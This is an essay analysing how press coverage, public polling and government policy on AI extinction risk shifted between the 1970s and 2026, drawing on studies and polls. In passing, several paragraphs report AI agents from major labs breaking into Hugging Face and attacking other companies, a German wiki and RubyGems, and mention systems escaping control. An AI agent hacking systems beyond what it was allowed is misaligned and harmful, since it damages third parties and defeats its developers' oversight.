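*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after, drawn from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share of sentences about AI that used language of warning roughly tripled. Two readers coded 400 sentences that mentioned a danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds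 of those from after. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, although vague threats with no stated cause also roughly doubled.

Leaders and experts became more prominent in the same articles, as one would expect if reporters were mostly passing on other people's alarm.

Extinction was still a small part of the coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37 percent covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31 percent covered malicious use, and 20 percent covered the safety and failures of AI systems. That last category includes extinction and loss of control, but also chatbots that work badly. The sample leaves out most paywalled newspapers because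 the team could not download their articles.

North American coverage of AI is more negative than coverage elsewhere, but the rest of North American news is negative too. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that mentioned it only in passing or by accident, from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33 percent of the North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41 percent of the comparison articles. In the other regions, 13 to 15 percent of the articles about AI were negative. The sample ends in September 2024, so it doesn't cover the alarm of 2026.

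### How a story gets made

Companies supply much of the news about AI. The Reuters Institute found in 2018 that nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

Journalists quote a small group of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research in which ten prominent scholars accounted for 70 percent of the media space given to AI experts in the United States and Britain over thirty years. A few reporters also dominate the coverage. In another sample, of 3,098 articles from four outlets over 11 years, Cade Metz wrote more than 200. Because the press relies on so few people, coverage can swing when two or three of them change their minds, as Hinton and Bengio did in 2023.

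Extreme quotations also get more coverage than detailed evidence. METR published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August 2026, but the heavy coverage came two weeks later, and Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) traced it to Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complained that journalists repeated such round numbers and seldom asked for evidence. He did not count any articles and was writing for a group that campaigns against the AI industry, but his complaint is plausible because a percentage is easy to quote and hard to check.

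The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon could testify to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, because he had worked at both, but had no special knowledge of whether humanity would survive. Marcus said the media too rarely distinguished between these two kinds of knowledge.

Reporters also tend to simplify disagreement, either into two camps or into a consensus. ABC News ran one story about divisions in the industry over Amodei's proposal and another about rare agreement between rivals. Both were accurate, but someone who read only one would have been misled. Dividing researchers into two camps is also inaccurate, since some of the specialists in Field's survey agreed with both. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and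 an analysis of millions of articles and posts from 2018 to 2024. It identifies whether to slow down or speed up as one of the main debates about AI, and notes that nuanced positions are hard to promote once people fall back on a familiar frame.

Some assumptions go unreported because both camps share them. Journalists often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change and treated its arrival as inevitable, according to the University of Manchester's description of a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, thinks this served the large technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to refuse AI altogether.

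### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. Many critics have also said that talk of doomsday distracts from present risks, often without explaining how.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms. Such talk is supposed to increase hype and investment, make technology executives more prominent, and thereby draw effort away from those harms. Each step could fail. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the fear and the investment, rather than the fear causing the investment. The step about executives is stronger, because executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract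 lawmakers.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

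The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harm slightly higher. The only result that supported the critics came from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

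This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. But critics such as Kate Crawford were also worried about institutions. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but an editor has only one front page and a senator has a limited number of hearings. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, not months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi leave open. It contrasts their result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

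Institutions' actions give mixed support to the charge that talk of extinction crowded out other concerns about AI. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one with harms to society such as bias and threats to elections. But Biden's executive order, signed the same week, covered existing harms too, and on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned such harms. Any crowding out should have been visible that week. Nobody can say what governments would have done if extinction had never come up, but the claim that it crowded out everything else looks wrong.

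### September 2026: overdue, or a panic?

Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in the left-wing American magazine The Nation, argued that the alarm was late. He relied more on the summer's disclosures than on Coxon. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic admitted that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta admitted to one hack. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry, though it called their actions at RubyGems "benign". In Current Affairs, also a left-wing magazine, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* took catastrophe seriously and asked why private companies had so much power over the future.

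Others on the left called it a panic. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blamed media that depend on advertising and clicks, and thought the real scandal was that American regulators no longer functioned. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointed to data centres and AI weapons as existing harms, and Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) made a similar case. In October Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* looked at effective altruists and related groups, who are common among both the people developing AI and those warning about it.

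The right was divided as well. *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (Dragu, 2026), published in The New American, asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. But Senator Hawley took up the Hugging Face break-in that month, and Steve Bannon had signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets had already concentrated on extinction and loss of control in their AI safety coverage between 2022 and 2024, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems with weak guardrails.

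Most of the sceptics' arguments were about motives or priorities. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) described a billionaires' campaign to profit from panic, which fits badly with Coxon's decision to give up Anthropic shares. In Britain, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Insiders do have interests and live among people who think alike, but they also see systems and hear conversations that outsiders cannot.

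Bode addressed the substance in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), but he attacked a claim the researchers had not made. He accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness, whereas the researchers had warned about systems that improve themselves and escape control. An agent needs no awareness to break into a website. His objection that reporters had explained the evidence badly was better founded. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), a media column in The Irish Times, Linehan also found that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

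### Who spoke first?

| Year | First warnings | Press | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Hawking in the spring, Musk in October | Covers the fear in late 2014 and 2015 | White House sets it aside in October 2016 |
| 2023 | Pause letter in March, Hinton on 1 May | Covers each within days; TIME's cover follows in June | Sunak acknowledges the risk on 24 May |
| 2026 | METR's report in late August, Coxon on 8 September | Coxon is on Anderson Cooper's programme by 10 September | Members of Congress demand action that week |

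In all three years, prominent people or insiders issued the warnings and journalists then spread them. The rise in general coverage of AI had a different cause each time. At The New York Times, it began in late 2009, after a front-page story about Horvitz's panel and five years before Musk spoke. In 2022, coverage jumped when ChatGPT came out, four months before the pause letter. By the time prominent people issued their warnings in 2023, editors already had a large audience for anything about AI.

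Journalists sometimes pressed officials and companies about AI risk as well as passing warnings on. TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide ban in 2023, and a reporter then asked the White House about it. In 2026 Reuters first reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked the German wiki, and Futrelle writes that the report forced the company to acknowledge the attack.

Press coverage probably affected officials more than researchers. Most politicians ignored the Hugging Face break-in until the coverage of September 2026, though some may have reacted to Coxon's thread, or to voters who had read it, rather than to the coverage. Researchers' median estimate of the risk stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, even as coverage multiplied.

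The press kept covering AI risk when officials lost interest in it. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, the year of the Paris summit. The category is broad, chosen to find risks that might move share prices, so an article could count without mentioning extinction.

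## Has AI risk become a partisan issue?

In 2023 American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. The polling company YouGov found 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives concerned. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 17-point gap comes almost entirely from liberals growing more worried.

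On 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter became public, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, "if at all", that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). On 20 November, 43 percent of 1,989 adults were concerned, and a year later 36 percent of 1,110 adults were, as MarketingProfs reports. Public concern therefore fell at about the same time as concern among governments.

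People choose the labels "liberal" and "conservative" for themselves, so part of the change could come from worried moderates who began calling themselves liberals. That is unlikely to account for all 19 points, and the parties moved in a similar way. In August 2023, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). In March 2026, YouGov found 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The second question didn't name AI, and some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. But the result suggests that a gap had opened six months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the alarm in September can't be the whole cause.

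### How the question changes the size of the divide

Democrats and Republicans largely agree that AI poses some risk but disagree about how serious it is, and the divide looks widest when pollsters count only the strongest answers. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September 2026. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) calls AI "relatively nonpartisan" because 84 to 87 percent of each party group saw some risk to society. Only 40 percent of Americans in that survey thought generative AI very or extremely risky for society, so the 84 to 87 percent must include many people who see a modest risk.

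Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found 73 percent of Americans concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is higher than YouGov's figure for liberals alone. The difference may be partly due to wording, because it is easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race.

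A comment in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that the word "concerned" makes YouGov's question ambiguous. One person may answer "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, and another because it would be dreadful, however unlikely. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 citizens about nine possible causes of extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, but 25 percent were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion.

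YouGov used the same poll to check whether its first question had pushed people towards worry. It moved the question about a pause in AI development to after the one on extinction, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46 percent. It also tried three versions of the pause question. Support was 57 percent without arguments, 61 percent when the question quoted the signatories' fears, and 60 percent when it also quoted their critics. What people were asked to judge therefore mattered much more than the order of the questions or the arguments in them, which made little difference.

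The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. But about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. Someone who wants AI kept under control but also wants to beat China has a reason to worry less about its speed.

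| What people said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten human existence | YouGov, August 2023 | 75% | 78% |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov, March 2026 | 46% | 37% |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" | Economist/YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Keeping AI under human control is highly important | AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% | About 80% |

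### Both parties are divided

Politicians disagree about AI risk within each party as well as between parties. David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, both allies of President Trump, are accelerationists, meaning that they want AI developed as fast as possible. Steve Bannon, who once worked for Trump, signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation before releasing them.

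The clearest vote came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that Republicans in Congress had put into Trump's budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for years. Some senators wanted to protect children or musicians in their states and gave little thought to loss of control, so the vote is better evidence of distrust of the industry than of worry about extinction. Voters seem to have agreed with the Senate. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, surveyed voters three times in 2025 and found heavy opposition in both parties to overriding state laws. The margin was closer in the spring of 2026, when YouGov (2026) found 40 percent against, 31 percent in favour and 30 percent not sure. In the same poll, 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 4 percent wanted less.

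Trump took up the policy anyway, with an order against state AI laws in December 2025. Two months later the White House opposed a Republican legislator's bill in Utah that would have made AI companies publish safety plans. Republicans who want such rules, unlike Democrats, now have to defy a president of their own party.

On the Democratic side, Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building AI data centres, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. A moratorium would also slow the most advanced AI, because developers need the data centres to train it. But the position was also popular for more ordinary reasons. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll in which 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and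 noise. In November 2025, Democrats had won two seats on Georgia's utility commission by campaigning on power bills. By October 2026, data centres were prominent in several of the major midterm races.

Other Democrats had been the AI industry's most useful allies, above all in defeating California's SB 1047, although its author was a Democrat too.

The industry spent money on both parties. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The Star reported that by March 2026 Andreessen and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First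 Action, which two former congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat, set up to support candidates who favour safeguards.

Each network had one arm for Republican candidates and another for Democratic ones. This makes sense for donors, since a company tied to one party is at risk in every election. The networks thus used most of the known money to reward friends and punish critics in both parties, which worked against a clean partisan split.

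### How party cues work

Few voters have studied AI, so many will rely on elite cues, which are signals from a trusted leader or party about what to think. The political scientist John Zaller explained in 1992 how this can divide the public. When leaders of both parties agree, people who follow politics adopt the shared view regardless of their party. Once the leaders disagree, people who follow politics adopt their own party's view, while people who ignore politics change least. The partisan gap should therefore appear first among the best informed, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused it.

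The effect can override what people would otherwise prefer. In an experiment published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare policy and told them which party supported it. Liberal students backed the strict policy if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives backed the generous one if they thought Republicans did. Most believed they had judged the policy on its content.

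A trusted leader could probably change many voters' views on AI risk, because those views have little effect on their priorities. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) notes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 25 percent of voters held the first view without ranking the issue. They may not really believe it, or they may think that no politician can do anything about it.

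In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. But the warning, the people giving it, or both could have put conservatives off, and because the message named all three executives at once, we can't tell whether one of them in particular did. It is at least odd that Musk's name didn't help, since he had been Trump's biggest donor in 2024. A direct test of partisanship would compare how people react to the same AI policy with a Republican's name on it, a Democrat's name, or none.

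Engagious also found that people supported all six policies it tested, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners might therefore be able to argue for a kill switch on grounds other than extinction, since it would require no sacrifice from most voters. This would be harder for a long slowdown, because voters would have to give up some economic growth and would want to know why.

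### Which side of the evidence is stronger?

Cues from political leaders explain only part of the YouGov series. The Economist/YouGov poll began four days after Trump dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax. Some Republicans must have followed his lead, but 29 percent still told the pollsters that the risks were very serious. Conservatives' concern about extinction also did not fall between 2023 and September 2026. It might have risen, as liberals' concern did, if a President they trusted had also warned about AI, but nobody can check that.

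Liberals had several possible reasons to change their views. Their own politicians were demanding action, and the President they disliked was dismissing the danger. The heads of the largest technology companies had also sat behind him at his 2025 inauguration, which may have made AI less appealing to people who voted against him. Differences in news coverage are a less likely reason, since right-leaning outlets had devoted more of their AI safety coverage to extinction, at least until late 2024.

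Some of the party gap in any single poll is an age gap, because younger people worry more about AI and also lean Democratic. In April 2023, when liberals and conservatives still agreed, YouGov found 60 percent of adults under 30 concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people 65 and over. Younger people were still more worried in September 2026, according to Ortutay and Sanders. But age can't explain why the ideological gap grew, since young people were no less liberal in 2023.

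The evidence that Republicans and Democrats agree is much stronger on policy. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Republicans are a little over a quarter of adults, so even if the other 14 percent were all Republicans, about half of Republicans would still support the requirement. The true share is almost certainly higher. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

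These questions are easy to agree with because they name no party and the only drawback they mention is slower development. Support for independent standards might shrink if a Democratic bill came to a vote and the President told Republicans it would let China take the lead. California and New York, the first states to pass safety laws for the most advanced models, both had Democratic governors and legislatures, so lawmaking has split along party lines more than voters have.

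The public has not yet decided which party to trust with AI. In April 2026, Fox News found that 51 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle it better and 46 percent Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. When AP-NORC let people choose neither party in September, 39 percent did, while only 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own party was better on AI.

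## What best explains the reversals?

Political scientists had explanations for the rise and fall of public alarm long before anyone applied them to AI. The American economist Anthony Downs published one of the best known in 1972, when Americans had suddenly begun to worry about pollution. He called it the issue-attention cycle. A blog post, *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), reproduces his account of its five stages:

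1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Dramatic events, or something else, alarm the public, which is also confident that somebody can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and require sacrifices from large groups, including some who benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, push the subject out of their minds or get bored. By then another problem is usually entering the second stage.
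5. The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but the institutions founded during the alarm almost always survive.

Official concern about AI followed these stages quite closely from 2023 to 2025. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" in June 2023, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). The fight over SB 1047 then made the costs of regulation visible, and by the Paris summit most leaders preferred to talk about investment. The safety institutes survived under new names. Downs's stages fit the 1970s less well, because the warnings faded then after machines disappointed people, and nobody had yet proposed an expensive remedy.

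Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. Those that do usually cause suffering to a minority, often under 15 percent of the population, and arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. They are also unexciting, or no longer exciting. Riots held Americans' attention while they were on television every night, and interest in their causes dropped when the coverage did. Loss of control of AI would affect everyone, but it has hurt almost nobody so far, so few people have a personal reason to keep thinking about it. But a series of break-ins by AI agents could hold attention much as the riots did.

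Downs relied on his own observations, but *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s and could be compared, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. This supports Downs's claim that a problem rarely returns to its old obscurity. However, a reorganisation is only a rough sign of concern, and a growing government would reorganise more often anyway.

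Peters and Hogwood also distinguish abolishing an organisation from replacing it. In 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order but replaced the AI Safety Institute with a body that still tested models. When officials became worried about hacking in 2026, they already had that body to build on.

### Why governments act on some alarms and not others

One explanation comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist, who argued in 1984 that a government is likely to act when three "streams" come together. He called such a moment a policy window. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the streams as problems competing for officials' attention, proposals that people have already prepared, and politics, which includes who holds office, what interest groups want and what officials take the national mood to be. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe policy windows as often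 fleeting. Either a disaster or a new administration can open one, according to SuperSummary's guide to Kingdon's book.

In Britain, a problem, a proposal and political support came together in 2023. ChatGPT had created the problem, a summit and a testing institute were cheap proposals, and Rishi Sunak wanted both. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, suspected that he also wanted a legacy and a distraction from troubles at home, but thought people should take him at his word because the summit was unlikely to win many votes. California's SB 1047 also had a problem and a detailed proposal behind it, but it lacked the governor's support.

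Kingdon's account also helps to explain why the concern of 2023 was easy to drop. Tech Policy Press's *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* points out that the window opened before most of the seriously harmful capabilities had appeared. Legislators were therefore trying to regulate systems that did not yet exist, and officials could lose interest without ignoring any victims.

The account's weakness is that it is much easier to apply afterwards than in advance. A historian can explain any government action by saying that the three streams met, and any inaction by saying that one was missing.

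Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for something that pushes a problem onto the agenda. He included disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience, so Biden's viewing of *Mission: Impossible* might qualify. Thomas Birkland, who co-wrote *During Disaster*, later narrowed the definition to sudden, fairly rare events that harm an identifiable place or group, or reveal possible future harm to one. Officials and the public must also learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which ones will matter.

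Birkland compared the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant ten years earlier. The spill did highly visible damage and ended 14 years of deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The nuclear accident had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

The Hugging Face break-in was sudden, rare and alarming, but it resembled Three Mile Island more than the oil spill. Hardly anyone could see the damage, and most politicians ignored it for two months. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which policy windows tended to open after repeated experience of the same problem rather than after single events. The events of 2026 were closer to that pattern, since the break-in, other companies' admissions of similar incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation followed one another within a few months.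 At a 2026 conference covered in IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026), Simon MacDougall, a privacy executive, said that the biggest event isn't always the one that leads to new rules.

### The trouble with the hype cycle

Business writers often explain AI's ups and downs with the hype cycle, a model from the consultancy Gartner. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes how users and journalists become too enthusiastic about a new technology and then disillusioned. In the full model, the technology recovers as people learn what it is good for.

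The Economist combined Gartner's data with its own and estimated that perhaps only a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into what Gartner calls the "trough of disillusionment", about six in ten never recover. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports.

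The model also doesn't specify how long a stage lasts or how to measure enthusiasm, so a believer can call almost any bad year a trough. In 2025 many company bosses were becoming disillusioned with AI, according to The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, while the number of people using ChatGPT each week had doubled since February to about 800 million. Dating the trough therefore requires deciding whose enthusiasm counts. And the model describes hopes for a technology, which don't necessarily rise and fall with fears of it.

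### Six causes and five swings

These models suggest where to look, but none was designed for AI risk. The table compares six more specific causes with the five main swings. "No test" means that a cause had no chance to show its effect, for example when a cause that could only reduce concern did not occur in that period.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it drives the swings | 1970s: warnings fade | 2014–2015: famous people warn | 2023: governments respond | 2024–2025: officials retreat | 2026: alarm returns |
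|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability demonstrations | Concern rises when machines do something new and falls when they stall | Fit | Partial fit | Fit | Misfit | Fit |
| Incidents | Concern rises after a machine does harm and fades in quiet years | Weak fit | Misfit | Misfit | Weak fit | Fit |
| Disappointed hype | Concern falls after promises fail | Fit | No test | No test | Misfit | No test |
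| Scandals | Concern falls after worried people disgrace themselves | Misfit | No test | Misfit | Partial fit | No test |
| Changes of government | Official concern changes when new leaders take office | No clear link | No test | Misfit | Partial fit | Misfit |
| Commercial or strategic interest | Concern rises where alarm pays and falls where caution is expensive | Partial fit | Misfit | Disputed | Fit | Partial fit |

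Demonstrations of new AI capabilities fit the reversals best. Deep learning's successes preceded the warnings of 2014, and ChatGPT preceded those of 2023. In 2026, companies reported that AI was helping to build its successors. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites research showing that coverage of generative AI jumped with major breakthroughs and policy debates.

But a demonstration isn't enough. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Looking through a policy window*, an analysis of 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government curated between 2016 and 2020, found that they paid minimal attention to focusing events (sudden events that expose a problem) or to signs of social and ethical problems. Perhaps ChatGPT had more effect because officials could use it themselves.

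The retreat of 2025 is a bigger problem for this explanation, because AI was improving quickly at the time. DeepSeek's R1 was an impressive demonstration, but officials in Washington took it mainly as a reason to move faster. So a new capability can put AI on the agenda without determining whether officials respond with fear or ambition.

Incidents explain less of the history than one might expect. Before 2026 there was no serious case of AI agents escaping their developers' control, so incidents can't have caused the alarm of 2014 or 2023. The absence of serious incidents when concern fell is only weak evidence for the explanation, since most years had none, including those in which concern rose.

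Disappointment after hype explains the reversal of the 1970s well but that of 2025 badly, because GPT-5 disappointed people only in August, six months after the Paris summit. It may have reassured officials who had already lost interest, but it can't be why they lost it.

Scandals explain the reversals least well. Official concern peaked a year after FTX collapsed. The crisis at OpenAI is a better candidate because official concern later declined, although governments obtained the Seoul promises before that decline.

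### Did governments change, or change their minds?

Similar warnings seem to have had different effects under different governments. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of leading companies warned of extinction, and Biden signed a broad executive order within five months. In 2026 some of the same company heads warned again, and Trump called the fear a hoax. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 signatories asked for nothing specific, while Amodei, in his 2026 essay, asked the whole industry to slow down. The same President might have agreed with the first warning and still rejected the second.

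Several governments also changed course without changing leaders. Within eight weeks, Britain went from promising light regulation to discussing existential threats. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes this shift to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. France turned against strict rules under the same President who had supported them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a narrower law a year later. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, then blocked two models in 2026.

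A new government can therefore end a policy at once, but changes of government don't explain most of the reversals. They also matter less where officials share a view of the danger. After British voters replaced Sunak's government in 2024, the new government continued the work on loss of control at the institute he had founded.

Strategic interest explains the retreat better than the revival. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that an administration that treats American leadership in technology as a matter of national security can portray any slowdown as dangerous. That fits Trump's reaction to Amodei. But America was competing with China in 2023, 2025 and 2026, so the rivalry alone can't explain why concern fell in 2025 and rose in the other two years. DeepSeek's success made the rivalry feel more urgent in early 2025, so the table marks strategic interest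 as fitting that swing.

Commercial pressure works in a similar way. Officials already faced it in 2023, when France and Germany resisted European rules for general-purpose models. Companies could also drop a promise with little consequence once governments stopped asking about it. Wildeford noticed that France's Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had none to show at the Paris summit, and that nobody seemed to care.

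The most plausible explanation combines several of these causes. New capabilities set off the rises, along with incidents in 2026. How long official concern lasted depended on what would have to be given up to act and on who was in office. This fits Downs's third stage and Kingdon's emphasis on politics. Scandals or hype are needed to explain only the 1970s.

Five episodes are too few to establish what caused the swings. The table has more candidate causes than episodes to test them on, so one could find a plausible explanation for almost any sequence of events. The episodes also aren't independent, since researchers who became interested in 2015 were available to advise governments in 2023, and Trump was reacting partly to what Biden had done. Causes also coincided. Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, so nobody can observe how either alone would have affected American policy.

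The causes in the table mostly explain changes in public warnings, press attention and policy, since researchers' estimates of the risk hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. A cause that doesn't explain official concern could still have changed what some researchers privately thought.

### Do companies stoke fear for profit?

The entry marked "disputed" is a popular explanation of 2023, that AI companies frighten people because they benefit from the fear. People who make this charge often confuse three motives. A company might want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to obey. It might want investors to think that anything dangerous enough to end the world must be valuable. Or it might want politicians to focus on the distant future instead of the harm its products do now.

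Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies distract from present harms by talking about enormous future ones, instead of disputing the present harms as tobacco companies did. From 1953, cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He considers the AI companies' tactic new, since even the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to worry about, had always played them down. He also points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it. Elon Musk, the most prominent of them, announced a new AI company that July.

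Musk's conduct is hard to reconcile with the letter he signed. The other executives' conduct has a more innocent explanation, since none could safely have paused alone. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw that the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

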